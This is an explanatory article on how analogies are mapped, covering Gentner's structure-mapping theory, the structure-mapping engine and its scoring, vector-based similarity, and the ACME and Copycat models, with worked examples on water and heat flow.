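# How analogies are mapped: identical relations, graded similarity, and what neural networks learn

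## Analogical mapping and the two questions about it

An analogy is a comparison between two situations that share a pattern of relations, whether or not the things in them resemble each other. Gentner and Forbus (2025) give a legal example. When the US Supreme Court struck down parts of the Voting Rights Act in 2013, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that this was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are still dry. To follow the objection, a reader has to see that the Act corresponds to the umbrella and discrimination to the rain. Cognitive scientists call this step mapping, and they use the same word for the resulting set of correspondences between the elements of the two situations. Each situation is called an analog. The better-known one is the source (called the "base" in much of the literature), and the one it helps to explain is the target.

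Psychologists first studied four-term analogies, in which A is to B as C is to D, such as "horse is to donkey as wolf is to what?" In the 1980s, as Gentner recounts in *Analogy* (2025), they turned to more complex analogies, partly because of research on how people carry a solution from one problem to another. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) proposed a theory of how people interpret analogies, and a computer simulation of the theory followed in 1986. Models that compare vectors learned from text came much later, including the one in *Probabilistic Analogical Mapping with Semantic Relation Networks* (Lu, Ichien and Holyoak, 2021). Much of the recent argument is about large language models, which answer many analogy problems even though nobody designed a mapping procedure into them.

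### Water flow and heat flow

A standard example explains heat by comparing it with water. A pipe connects a large beaker of water to a small vial. The pressure is higher in the beaker, so water flows into the vial. In the other situation a metal bar connects warm coffee to an ice cube, and heat flows along the bar. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, wrote out what a learner might know about each situation as a handful of statements. Slightly simplified, they are:

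| Water flow (source) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| W1: GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)) | H1: GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)) |
| W2: FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | H2: FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| W3: CAUSE(W1, W2) | (no counterpart) |
| W4: GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)) | (no counterpart) |
| W5: LIQUID(water) | H3: LIQUID(coffee) |

GREATER and FLOW are relations because they link two or more things. Each place in a relation is a role. FLOW has roles for the starting point, the end point, the thing that flows and the channel. The role binding specifies which thing fills which role, and is shown here by the order of the names inside the brackets. FLOW(vial, beaker, water, pipe) has the same relation and things as W2 but describes water running the other way. LIQUID is an attribute, not a relation, because it applies to a single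 thing. CAUSE is a higher-order relation because it links statements. W3 means that the difference in pressure causes the flow.

The intended mapping pairs beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube, water with heat, and pipe with bar. Two constraints lead to it. Under the one-to-one constraint, each element of one analog corresponds to at most one element of the other. Under parallel connectivity, if two statements correspond, the things in their matching roles must correspond too. So matching W2 with H2 determines all four object pairs, whether or not the objects resemble each other. Gentner and Forbus give a smaller example: "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." Fluffy appears in both sentences, but the Fluffy who runs away in the first corresponds to Squeaky, who runs away in the second.

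The new information comes from W3, since the heat column has no statement of why heat flows. Replacing each source element in W3 with its counterpart gives CAUSE(H1, H2), which means that the difference in temperature causes the flow of heat. This is a candidate inference, a statement about the target that the mapping lets us project from the source. It is true in this case, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that, so a learner still has to check it against what is known about heat.

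Even this small example allows rival mappings. Water and coffee are both liquids, so W5 matches H3, but starting from that match pairs coffee with water instead of with the beaker. A subtler rival uses W4, which also has the form GREATER, matches H1 as well as W1 does, and yields the same object pairs. But diameter is not part of the causal statement, so a mapping built on W4 cannot support the inference about temperature. Choosing W1 over W4 is an instance of systematicity, the preference for mappings that align connected systems of relations over isolated matches.

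Gentner wanted this preference to work without any knowledge of what the statements are about. In an example from her 1983 paper, a hearer knows that a vessel of water has a lid and that puncturing the vessel causes the water to flow out. If the target is a warm house in winter, the second fact is plainly more useful. A rule that favours causes would select it, but would also limit analogy to causal subjects. Systematicity selects it because the causal statement contains other statements, while the statement about the lid stands alone. Falkenhainer and colleagues wrote a program, the structure-mapping engine, that applies the same preference and rates the flow mapping above the one that pairs the two liquids.

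### How many mappings there are

Four objects on each side allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 complete one-to-one assignments, few enough to check by hand. Ten on each side allow 3,628,800, and twenty allow about 2.4 billion billion. Real analogies also leave some elements unmatched, and allowing any number of unmatched elements raises the count for ten objects on each side to about 235 million.

Finding the best mapping is hard because the value of each pair depends on the other pairs. Beaker–coffee is a good pair if vial goes with ice cube but a pointless one if vial goes with bar, because only the first combination preserves the flow. If every pair instead had a fixed score, such as 5 points for beaker–coffee and 1 for beaker–bar, standard methods would find the best total quickly, even with hundreds of elements. Gentner and Forbus class mapping as a graph-matching problem, one of the NP-complete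 problems, for which the amount of computation generally grows exponentially with the size of the input. A workable model therefore needs some way to discard most candidates early, or to approach a good mapping without listing the alternatives. Either way, it needs a rule for which relations can match and how well.

### Identical symbols or similar vectors

W2 and H2 match easily because both contain the same word, FLOW. Must two relations have the same symbol to match, or is some degree of similarity enough?

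Gentner assumed in 1983 that matching relations are identical, and defended the choice in a footnote. If relations need only be similar, one has to say what makes them similar. The obvious answer, that their components are similar, raises the same question about the components, and so on without end. She proposed restating similarity as identity among some number of components. In the 1989 program, relations "must always match identically". The program made an exception for functions such as PRESSURE and TEMPERATURE because it treated them as indirect ways of referring to things (here, quantities). Without that exception, W1 could not match H1.

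The rule has since loosened a little. Gentner and Forbus discuss the pair "Fido raced around after Fluffy" and "Mary repeatedly texted Fred". Racing after and texting are different relations, but a person may redescribe both as pursuing, and they then match because they share a symbol. This is part of tiered identicality, under which relations must be identical to match, except in limited cases that a larger matching structure can justify.

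Lu and colleagues object that symbols can't be more or less similar to each other. As symbols, *harm* is no closer to *injure* than it is to *heal*. A model can add a taxonomy of similar relations, but somebody has to supply it, and it restricts what the model can match. A modeller who writes the inputs by hand can also make them suit the matching algorithm without meaning to. Whoever put FLOW in both columns had already noticed that heat can be thought of as something that flows, which is a good part of what the learner was supposed to discover.

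The alternative is to represent words and relations as vectors. An embedding is a vector of numbers, learned from data, that stands for a word, object or other item. Lu and colleagues use embeddings of 300 numbers per word, which a program called Word2vec learned from a collection of news articles. Words that occur in similar contexts receive similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

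cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors' corresponding numbers and adds the products, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, perpendicular ones score 0 and opposite ones score −1. Cosine similarity therefore gives each pair of relations a graded score, whereas the identity rule only determines whether they are the same.

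Vectors offer a way to stop Gentner's regress. Their components are numbers, so comparing them takes only one step. The seventeenth number in one vector is compared only with the seventeenth in the other, so the comparison still relies on a form of identity, that of position. The drawback is that a single number in a Word2vec embedding usually has no meaning that a person could name, whereas anyone can read W3.

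Vectors also do not record roles by themselves. The sum of the embeddings of *dog*, *chase* and *cat* is the same for "dog chases cat" as for "cat chases dog". A model that uses graded similarity therefore needs some further mechanism to keep track of who does what to whom.

### Tables across analogs and tables within them

The phrase "similarity matrix" can refer to two different tables, and confusing them makes several models of analogy impossible to understand. One table compares the elements of the source with the elements of the target. The other records how the elements of a single analog relate to, or resemble, one another. The mapping is separate from both and can be written as a third table.

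| Table | Rows and columns | A cell from the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-analog similarity matrix | Source elements against target elements | Water and coffee: fairly similar, since both are liquids |
| Within-analog relation matrix | Elements of one analog against the same elements | Beaker and vial: higher pressure in the first |
| Mapping matrix | Source elements against target elements | Beaker and coffee: 1, they correspond |

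A cross-analog table of objects alone would be misleading in the water example, since its strongest entry is probably the wrong pair. The relations are in the within-analog tables, one for water and one for heat. A model can compare these tables cell by cell, for example comparing the relation from beaker to vial with the relation from coffee to ice cube. The results form a second cross-analog table, which contains the similarities between relations. This table grows modestly with the number of objects. With ten objects in each analog, there are 90 ordered pairs per analog and 90 × 90 = 8,100 relation comparisons, compared with 3.6 million possible one-to-one assignments. Finding the assignment that best agrees with all the similarities takes much more computation than calculating them.

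The distinction is even less clear in language models, because they process both analogs as one text. A table of similarities among all the words in that text has four blocks. Two contain similarities between words in the same analog, and two contain similarities between words in different analogs, but nothing in the table marks the boundary between these blocks.

### Whether a trained network finds correspondences

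In the models described so far, a designer supplies a process that compares two analogs. Lu and colleagues contrast this with end-to-end learning, in which a network receives raw input, such as pixels or text, and training adjusts its connections until it gives the right answers. One dataset for such training contains 1.42 million visual puzzles. Lu and colleagues hold that these networks have no separable process for assessing the similarity of two analogs. Designers do not build one in, but this leaves open whether a network trained only to give answers learns a procedure for finding correspondences.

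A distinction from research on vision explains why the answers alone cannot settle this. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) separated three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information, using a cash register as his example. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. The register adds, because the rules people expect of a bill (buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the goods doesn't change the total) are the rules of addition. The algorithmic level covers how it adds, meaning which notation it uses and which steps it follows. The implementation level covers what physically carries out those steps. A child who adds from right to left and carries digits may follow the same algorithm as the register, with entirely different hardware.

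For the water example, the computational problem is to find the correspondences that respect both constraints and preserve the largest connected system of relations. Many algorithms could solve it. A program could score all 24 assignments, start from the two FLOW statements and pair the objects in matching positions, or adjust a table of graded similarities until one assignment stands out. A system whose training text included this comparison could also reproduce "the temperature difference causes the flow of heat" from memory, without computing any correspondence. All of these methods give the correct answer to this one problem, so a correct answer is weak evidence of mapping. Four-term analogies are even weaker evidence because, as Lu and colleagues point out, the format already pairs A with C and B with D, leaving the solver no mapping to find.

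Marr's own remedy was to look at errors, because he observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed two algorithms for stereo vision, which matches the image in one eye with the image in the other. Both algorithms were based on the same theory of the problem, but experiments on human perception ruled out the first as the brain's method and favoured something like the second.

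The method also applies to language models, whose algorithms come from training rather than a programmer's specification, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). Their review describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) was asked how many letters a list contained. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, probably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. Someone who had tested only lists of 30 letters would have concluded that the model could count. *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines* recommends that evaluators look beyond accuracy and examine whether performance survives variations of the task and how a system solves it. With a neural network, researchers can also intervene causally, changing its internal state to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis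 predicts.

The distinction between symbols and vectors may not be clear-cut. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that symbolic systems describe the problems that minds and networks solve, at Marr's computational level, while the processes that solve them need not be symbolic. On that view, structure-mapping theory could be a good account of which answers are right even if nothing inside the network compares symbols. Vectors can also function as symbols. If every relation's vector is perpendicular to every other's, cosine similarity is 1 for the same relation and 0 for any two different ones, which is equivalent to the rule that only identical relations match. A network could therefore learn to match relations by identity, by degree of similarity, or strictly for some relations and loosely for others, and an observer would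 see only vectors in each case.

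## The structure-mapping engine: matching identical relations

The structure-mapping engine (SME) is a program that finds mappings by matching identical relations. Falkenhainer and colleagues described the original version in enough detail for others to rebuild it. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) describe a faster version with a different scoring rule in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*. Both versions implement Gentner's theory, so this section explains the theory's constraints before the program.

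### Four constraints and the reasons for them

The one-to-one constraint and parallel connectivity make inferences definite. Without the one-to-one constraint, the beaker could correspond to both the coffee and the ice cube, and any statement about the beaker would turn into two statements about heat, with no grounds for choosing between them. Without parallel connectivity, the two FLOW statements could match while the beaker corresponded to the ice cube, so the mapping would equate the two flows but reverse their direction.

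Tiered identicality keeps a mapping meaningful. GREATER and MARRIED-TO each link two things, so a program that matched relations by structure alone could pair them, and might produce a structurally perfect mapping between unrelated subjects.

Gentner's comparison of an atom to the solar system shows the reason for systematicity. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet. These two facts have the same form, but only the difference in mass carries over to the nucleus and the electron. Gentner explains that mass belongs to a system of dependent facts. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it, whereas reversing their temperatures would not change the orbits. Unlike an isolated match, a match within such a system brings further statements with it.

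SME detects such systems by their nesting. Objects have order 0, and a statement's order is one more than the highest order among its parts. FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) is therefore first-order, and a CAUSE statement that contains it is at least second-order.

The same constraints apply to ordinary similarity. Another star system resembles ours in both attributes and relations, which Gentner calls literal similarity. In an analogy, mainly the relations match, while in a mere-appearance match ("a sunflower looks like the sun"), mainly the attributes do. The 1989 program had a separate set of rules for each type, so someone had to know the type of comparison in advance. People often notice a likeness they weren't looking for, so the current version tries to match everything and determines the type from the result.

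### Local matches between water and heat

SME first pairs each statement about water with every statement about heat that has the same relation or attribute. It then pairs the items that fill matching roles in those statements. Each tentative pair is called a match hypothesis. At this stage, SME does not check whether the pairs are consistent with one another.

In the water and heat example, the differences in pressure (W1) and diameter (W4) each match the difference in temperature (H1). The two FLOW statements match, as do the statements that water and coffee are liquids. The program then pairs items that fill the same roles in matched statements, such as PRESSURE(beaker) with TEMPERATURE(coffee), beaker with coffee, and pipe with bar. The causal statement W3 has no match.

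The descriptions that Falkenhainer and colleagues gave the program also included the facts that water and coffee both have flat tops. With those facts included, the water description has 14 items and the heat description has 10, counting objects and every expression about them, so there are 140 possible pairs. SME proposed 14 of them. It did not propose pairing heat with the beaker, because no two matching statements have them in the same role.

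The 14 hypotheses contradict one another. Pressure and diameter compete for temperature, and water has two partners, heat and coffee.

### Why pressure beats diameter

SME next sorts the hypotheses into consistent clusters, which later papers call kernels. A cluster is a match between two statements and all the matches beneath it. The example yields five clusters, one each for pressure, diameter, flow, liquid and flat top. The program also records which clusters conflict.

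It then scores every hypothesis. In the 1989 version a match between statements earns points for local reasons, such as having the same relation and the same order, and passes 80% of its score down to the pairs in its roles. The FLOW match scores 0.79, so pipe–bar receives 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.632. When a pair receives evidence from several matches, the program combines the amounts by the rule

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

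The beaker–coffee pair gets 0.632 from FLOW and 0.570 each from the pressure and diameter matches, for a combined score of 1 − 0.368 × 0.430 × 0.430 = 0.932. Pairs that take part in a lot of matching structure therefore score highly, without any part of the program having to examine the whole structure.

The score of a mapping is the sum of the scores of its correspondences:

| Correspondences | Score | Pressure mapping | Diameter mapping |
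|---|---|---|---|
| GREATER with GREATER | 0.65 | included | included |
| Two pressures, or two diameters, with two temperatures | 2 × 0.712 | included | included |
| Beaker–coffee and vial–ice cube | 2 × 0.932 | included | included |
| FLOW with FLOW | 0.79 | included | absent |
| Water–heat and pipe–bar | 2 × 0.632 | included | absent |
| **Total** | | **5.99** | **3.94** |

Without the flow matches, the two mappings would tie, because pressure and diameter occur in statements of exactly the same form. The structural constraints would allow the flow cluster to join the diameter cluster, since both pair the beaker with the coffee and the vial with the ice cube. It joins the pressure cluster instead because SME first merges clusters that belong to the same larger statement in the source, and W3 contains both the pressure difference and the flow. The merged cluster then conflicts with the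 diameter cluster. If W3 were missing, SME would build both combinations, and each would score 5.99.

So the causal statement determines which mapping scores higher, even though it has no match in the heat description and adds no points of its own. The pressure mapping would win with any positive weights, because it has a counterpart for everything in the diameter mapping and also contains the flow matches. This is reassuring because structure-mapping theory does not specify the weights, and Falkenhainer and colleagues had not systematically tested how much the program's rankings depend on them.

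Diameter would matter in a different lesson. Falkenhainer and colleagues imagine one about a metal ball bearing and a marble that have equal mass but differ in specific heat, the amount of heat needed to warm them by a degree. A container's diameter affects how much it holds, so diameter would then be part of the relevant system.

The current version scores matches differently, according to *The SME algorithm, version 4*, the technical supplement to the paper by Forbus and colleagues. A match starts at 0.0005 if it pairs objects or identical relations and at 0.0002 otherwise, then gains eight times the score of each match directly above it. In units of 0.0001, the FLOW match starts at 5 and gives pipe–bar 5 + 8 × 5 = 45. The GREATER match also starts at 5, raises the match of PRESSURE with TEMPERATURE to 2 + 8 × 5 = 42, and through it adds 336 to beaker–coffee. Each level of nesting multiplies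 the score about eightfold, so depth counts for much more than it did in 1989. The new rule also no longer gives beaker–coffee credit from both the pressure match and the diameter match, which no mapping could contain together.

### Projecting the cause

To find candidate inferences, SME searches for source statements that overlap the mapping but aren't in it. The mapping includes both parts of W3 but not W3 itself, so SME projects the causal inference about heat, CAUSE(H1, H2). The diameter mapping yields no inference.

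If the heat description had not mentioned flow, the pressure cluster would still match, and SME would project both the cause and the flow onto heat. But water and pipe would have no counterparts, so the program would insert placeholders meaning "something like water" and "something like a pipe". Forbus and colleagues compare the water placeholder to caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat was. Caloric doesn't exist, which shows why the inferences need checking.

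The current version of the engine gives each inference two scores. Support measures how much of the mapping supports the inference, and extrapolation measures how much of the inference is new. Neither score estimates whether the inference is true.

### Greedy merging and what it costs

The 1989 program built every consistent mapping that could not be extended. This was quick for most inputs, but in the worst case the last step took time proportional to N factorial, where N is the size of the descriptions. The worst case is a flat list that repeats one attribute or relation, because every statement in one description can then match every statement in the other, and there is no nesting to rule out any matches.

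The current program merges clusters greedily. It first combines those that belong to the same source statement, as before. It then starts with the highest-scoring combination and goes through the rest in descending order, adding each one that is consistent with those already accepted. To produce a second mapping, it starts again from the best combination not yet used. It returns at most three mappings by default and discards any that score less than 80% of the best. The diameter mapping's 1989 score is only 66% of the best, so the program would discard it. Forbus and colleagues regard these limits as a rough model of human capacity limits, though users can change both.

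If each description has n items, there are at most n² match hypotheses, and the number of clusters grows no faster than that. Sorting k clusters takes on the order of k log k steps. With k = n², this is 2n² log n, so the running time is bounded by O(n² log n). For n = 20 and logarithms to base 2, n² log n is about 1,700, compared with 2.4 billion billion possible assignments of objects. Forbus and colleagues also measured more than 5,800 comparisons from simulation studies and found that the bound greatly overstates the time SME needs. Adding statements to a description can even make SME faster, if they join small clusters into large ones.

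The greedy procedure does not guarantee the best mapping. Suppose one cluster scores 10 points and conflicts with two others that score 7 each and are compatible with each other. The procedure takes the 10 first, although the two 7s together would score 14. The second mapping would combine the two 7s and recover the better answer, which is one advantage of returning several mappings. With more clusters and more conflicts, however, all three attempts can miss the optimum.

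### When the relations are not identical

The exception for functions such as PRESSURE and TEMPERATURE applies only when a larger match, here between the GREATER statements, already pairs them. Forbus and colleagues see the same flexibility in everyday speech, where people describe intelligence in terms of height ("Her IQ is through the roof") and time in terms of space ("Winter is behind us").

An optional rule called minimal ascension lets different relations match if they share a close superordinate, meaning a more general relation just above both in a taxonomy, and fill corresponding roles in two larger statements that already match. If the heat description used CONDUCT instead of FLOW, the FLOW cluster would disappear, and the pressure and diameter mappings would tie at 3.70 under the 1989 scoring rules. A taxonomy that listed conducting as a kind of flowing wouldn't help, because SME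 consults it only for statements that fill such roles, and the heat description contains no such larger statement. If the description already included a CAUSE statement linking the temperature difference to the conduction, the two CAUSE statements would match and SME would consult the taxonomy, but a learner who knew that much would not need the analogy.

Re-representation can solve the problem by rewriting one or both statements in more general terms before matching. For example, chasing and texting can both be rewritten as pursuing. The difficulty then becomes deciding which statements are worth rewriting, and how.

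Some versions of SME use vectors. Gentner and Forbus cite 2016 work on recognising paraphrases in which Chen Liang and colleagues made embeddings one component of SME's score. Graded similarity then affects how highly SME scores a correspondence, but the mapping must still satisfy the structural constraints. Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) point out that such representations are attractive in practice because they are fairly easy to construct from widely available data.

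The program MAC/FAC (for "many are called but few are chosen") also uses vectors, to search memory for a stored situation that resembles the current one. It summarises each description as a vector that records how often each predicate and function occurs, compares the vectors by their dot product, and passes the top few candidates to SME. The dot product is a quick estimate of how many local matches SME would find. Unlike in word embeddings, each position in these vectors stands for one symbol, so the similarity between CONDUCT in one description and FLOW in another adds nothing to the dot product.

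### Evidence from human judgements

In *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*, Clement and Gentner (1989; published as a journal article in 1991) tested whether people choose a match based on the system it belongs to. They invented their analogies so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. One source passage described the Tams, creatures that grind minerals out of rock with their underbellies. The Tams sometimes stop using their underbellies because they have exhausted the minerals in one spot and must move. The underbellies cannot function on a new rock because they have become specialised for the old one.

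The target passage described robots that gather data with probes. It included both corresponding facts, that the robots sometimes stop using their probes and that the probes cannot function on a new planet. In one version, the robots stopped because they had exhausted the data in one place, which matches the cause given for the Tams, but the probes failed on new planets because they were too delicate to survive the flight, which does not match. In the other version, only the second fact had a matching cause. The facts themselves were equally good matches in both versions.

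People preferred to include the fact whose cause also matched. In two further experiments, Clement and Gentner removed both facts from the target and asked for predictions. People predicted the fact that followed from the shared cause over another that was just as plausible. SME chooses between pressure and diameter in the same way. But the connecting relation was always causal, so the results fit equally well with a general preference for connected systems and with the narrower rule, which Gentner had rejected, that people favour causes.

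Other experiments concern the order of processing. SME first aligns the two analogs, treating them alike, and only then projects inferences from source to target. Metaphors seem to contradict this order, because "Some suburbs are parasites" makes sense but "Some parasites are suburbs" hardly does. This suggests that people extract an idea from *parasites* and apply it to *suburbs* from the start. Wolff and Gentner (2011), in *Structure-Mapping in Metaphor Comprehension*, tested this with 32 such metaphors. An earlier group of students, shown both directions side by side, had preferred the forward version 92% of the time.

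In the experiment with the shortest deadline, 32 students saw a sentence for either 500 or 1,600 milliseconds and had 400 milliseconds after it vanished to press a key for "comprehensible" or "incomprehensible". Besides metaphors in both directions there were literal statements ("Some birds are robins") and scrambled metaphors, which paired words from different metaphors ("Some rumors are jails"). The percentages judged comprehensible were:

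| Sentence | 500 ms | 1,600 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Literal statement | 75% | 94% |
| Forward metaphor | 36% | 55% |
| Reversed metaphor | 37% | 29% |
| Scrambled metaphor | 21% | 11% |

At the short deadline, a metaphor's direction made no difference to how often students accepted it. They weren't merely guessing, because they accepted metaphors in either direction more often than scrambled ones. By 1,600 milliseconds, they accepted forward metaphors much more often than reversed ones. In another experiment, 48 students accepted forward and reversed metaphors at similar rates with a 600-millisecond deadline, 39% and 36%. With 1,200 milliseconds, the rates were already 52% and 37%.

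Wolff and Gentner tested in two ways whether the students were just sensing an association between the two words of a metaphor, and found little evidence that they were. A measure based on which words occur in similar texts gave the metaphor pairs an average of 0.058, close to the 0.037 for scrambled pairs and far below the 0.461 for literal pairs. Seeing one word of a metaphor also did not help people recognise the other as a word any faster.

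The evidence for an early symmetric stage still depends on finding no early difference, and Wolff and Gentner had to exclude about a third of responses as too late or too early. The practice trials may have exaggerated the later difference, since the students were told they were wrong whenever they accepted a reversed metaphor. The results count against any model that begins by projecting a structure from the source. They don't show whether relations match by identity or by degree, because a comparison of vectors can be symmetric too.

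SME also predicts that people are faster to say two things are different when the things are very dissimilar, but faster to name a specific difference when they are similar. Very dissimilar things produce few local matches, so a person can stop comparing early and answer "different." People tend to name differences between things that fill the same role, such as the materials of two similar chairs. These differences emerge only once the alignment is complete, which happens sooner for similar pairs. Forbus and colleagues report that Eyal Sagi, Gentner and Andrew Lovett found both patterns in 2012, and say they know of no other simulation that predicts both.

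### Who chooses the symbols

Writing CONDUCT instead of FLOW produces a tie, which supports the oldest objection to SME. In *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992), David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued that the hard part of analogy is arriving at suitable descriptions, and that people revise their descriptions as they compare. On that view, a program that is given finished descriptions skips the hard part.

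Forbus, Gentner, Arthur Markman and Ronald Ferguson replied in 1998, in *Analogy Just Looks Like High Level Perception*. They argued that describing a situation and matching two descriptions are separate processes, and that a general matcher can alternate with other processes that revise its input. Copycat, the rival program from Hofstadter's group, solves analogies between strings of letters. They noted that it relied on concepts its designers had built in by hand.

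In their later paper, Forbus and colleagues concede much of the objection, which they call tailorability. They accept that modellers may unknowingly choose descriptions that make the simulation produce the right result. Their remedy is to take descriptions from another source. Falkenhainer and colleagues had already tried this in 1989 with the output of a program that simulates physical processes, and SME did better on those more complex descriptions of water and heat flow than on many handwritten ones.

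The most developed encoder is CogSketch, which converts drawings into statements such as "the circle is inside the square". In a 2009 study, Lovett and colleagues used it on geometric analogies of the form A is to B as C is to one of several figures. They drew the figures in PowerPoint and pasted them into CogSketch, which computed the relations. SME compared A with B, compared C with each possible answer, and then compared those comparisons with each other. If no answer was good enough, the model tried other ways of comparing the shapes, such as treating a change as a rotation instead of a reflection. People took longer on the problems where the model had to backtrack. This partly answers Chalmers and colleagues, because the model changes how it describes a figure when a comparison fails, and the problems that require this also take people longer.

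Lovett and Forbus (2017) applied CogSketch and SME to Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people pick the image that completes a pattern. Gentner and Forbus report that the model scored at the 61st percentile of human performance and call this evidence that SME performs in a humanlike way. The percentile alone is weak evidence, since different methods can reach the same total score. The response times for the geometric analogies are better evidence that the model and people share a procedure.

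Automatic encoding has reduced the room for tailoring representations to a task, particularly because CogSketch uses the same representations for geometric analogies, Raven's matrices and odd-one-out tasks with images. A relation chosen for one task has to be usable in the others. More recent versions also accept input from neural networks that recognise objects in images. CogSketch's designers still supply the vocabulary of relations, such as *above*, *touching* and *inside*, and SME can find a common relation only where that vocabulary, or a rule for revising it, provides the same word for both situations.

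## ACME, LISA and DORA: graded similarity inside structured models

Programs could match CONDUCT with FLOW as early as 1989, more than twenty years before Word2vec. They still worked with statements, roles and fillers, but they treated similarity of meaning as evidence for a correspondence and weighed it against other evidence.

### ACME: rival correspondences in a network

Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard's 1989 program ACME (Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine) builds a network in which each unit stands for one possible correspondence, such as beaker–coffee. A unit's activation, between −1 and 1, represents the current support for that correspondence. Two units excite each other if parallel connectivity links them, and inhibit each other if accepting both would give one element two partners. Pairs of relations get extra support in proportion to their similarity in meaning, and pairs that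 matter to the reasoner's goal can also get extra support.

SME forbids a mapping that gives the beaker two partners, whereas ACME only makes it less likely. PAM, the vector model of Lu and colleagues, uses ACME's soft constraints.

All the units update together, over and over, by the rule

a′ = a(1 − d) + E(1 − a) − I(1 + a)

Here a is a unit's activation, a′ is its next activation, and d is a decay rate. E is the total excitation the unit receives, and I is the total inhibition. Each input is the sender's activation multiplied by the strength of the link, and a unit with negative activation sends nothing. The factor (1 − a) shrinks as a approaches 1, and (1 + a) shrinks as a approaches −1, which keeps activations between −1 and 1.

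To settle a small network by hand, reduce the water description to FLOW(beaker, vial) and suppose that the heat description contains CONDUCT(coffee, ice cube) and COOL(ice cube, coffee). Matching FLOW with CONDUCT pairs the beaker with the coffee. Matching it with COOL pairs the beaker with the ice cube, which reverses the analogy. Let excitatory links have strength 0.1, inhibitory links 0.2, and d be 0.1. Similarity adds 0.08 to the excitation of FLOW–CONDUCT in every cycle and 0.02 to that of FLOW–COOL. (ACME would also create units for the vial and for whole statements. Leaving them out shortens the arithmetic.)

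All four units start at 0. In the first cycle only similarity has any effect, so the two relation pairs rise to 0.08 and 0.02. In the second, FLOW–CONDUCT becomes

0.08 × 0.9 + 0.08 × (1 − 0.08) − 0.2 × 0.02 × (1 + 0.08) = 0.141

and beaker–coffee receives its first excitation, 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008. The rest follows in the same way:

| Unit | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 4 | Cycle 10 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
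| FLOW–CONDUCT | 0.080 | 0.141 | 0.236 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| beaker–coffee | 0 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| FLOW–COOL | 0.020 | 0.021 | −0.010 | −0.18 | −0.38 |
| beaker–ice cube | 0 | 0.002 | −0.001 | −0.08 | −0.41 |

The network pairs the beaker with the cup of coffee because that pairing fits the better match between relations, although it has no information that the two objects are similar. If the two relation pairs had equal support, the two competing mappings would stay equally active. Excitation also runs from object pairs to relation pairs, so enough evidence from other statements that the beaker corresponds to the ice cube would outweigh the similarity of FLOW and CONDUCT.

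A network like this can settle into more than one coherent state. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, compared ACME's predictions with how people matched the 1991 Gulf crisis to the Second World War. If Bush is Franklin Roosevelt, the America of 1991 should correspond to the America of the 1940s, but if Bush is Winston Churchill, it should correspond to Britain. People also built coherent systems of roles, which differed from person to person.

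ACME may be too good at mapping to be a model of how people do it, though. Holyoak and Thagard devised a problem in which the meanings of the words don't help. Bill is smart and tall, Steve is smart, and Tom is timid and tall. Rover is hungry and friendly, Fido is hungry, and Blackie is frisky and friendly. The task is to match each boy with a dog and each of the boys' traits with one of the dogs'. The only consistent answer pairs Bill with Rover, Steve with Fido and Tom with Blackie. SME's default rule would find nothing to match, because the two descriptions share no predicates. ACME solves the problem as easily as a meaningful analogy. Six of eight students also solved it within three minutes, but Hummel and Holyoak (1997), in *Distributed Representations of Structure*, doubt that the students did it ACME's way. They report, from informal observation, that people tend to notice that Steve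 and Fido have one trait each and then work through the options as they would a puzzle. The more general complaint is that a problem doesn't become harder for ACME's algorithm, or for SME's, when it exceeds what a person can keep in mind.

Copycat, the letter-string program that Hofstadter developed with Melanie Mitchell, instead grades similarity by distance in a network of concepts. Nearby concepts slip into each other more readily, and the distances change as the program works. For example, given that *abc* changes to *abd*, Copycat has to change *xyz* "in the same way". It can't replace the last letter with its successor, because *z* has none. It can answer *wyz* by replacing the first letter with its predecessor, so that *last* slips to *first* and *successor* to *predecessor*. Once swapping one pair of opposites has proved useful, Copycat becomes more likely to swap others. ACME, by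 contrast, takes similarities as given. Burns and Holyoak tried ACME on Copycat's problems, but they had to supply statements such as "B is the successor of A", and finding such relations is a large part of Copycat's work. However, Copycat learns nothing from the problems it solves.

### Binding inside a vector

ACME does not represent what FLOW means, so a person has to supply the similarity score of 0.08. If relations and objects were represented as patterns of features, the model could compute similarity from the overlap between patterns, but it would need a separate way to encode which object fills which role.

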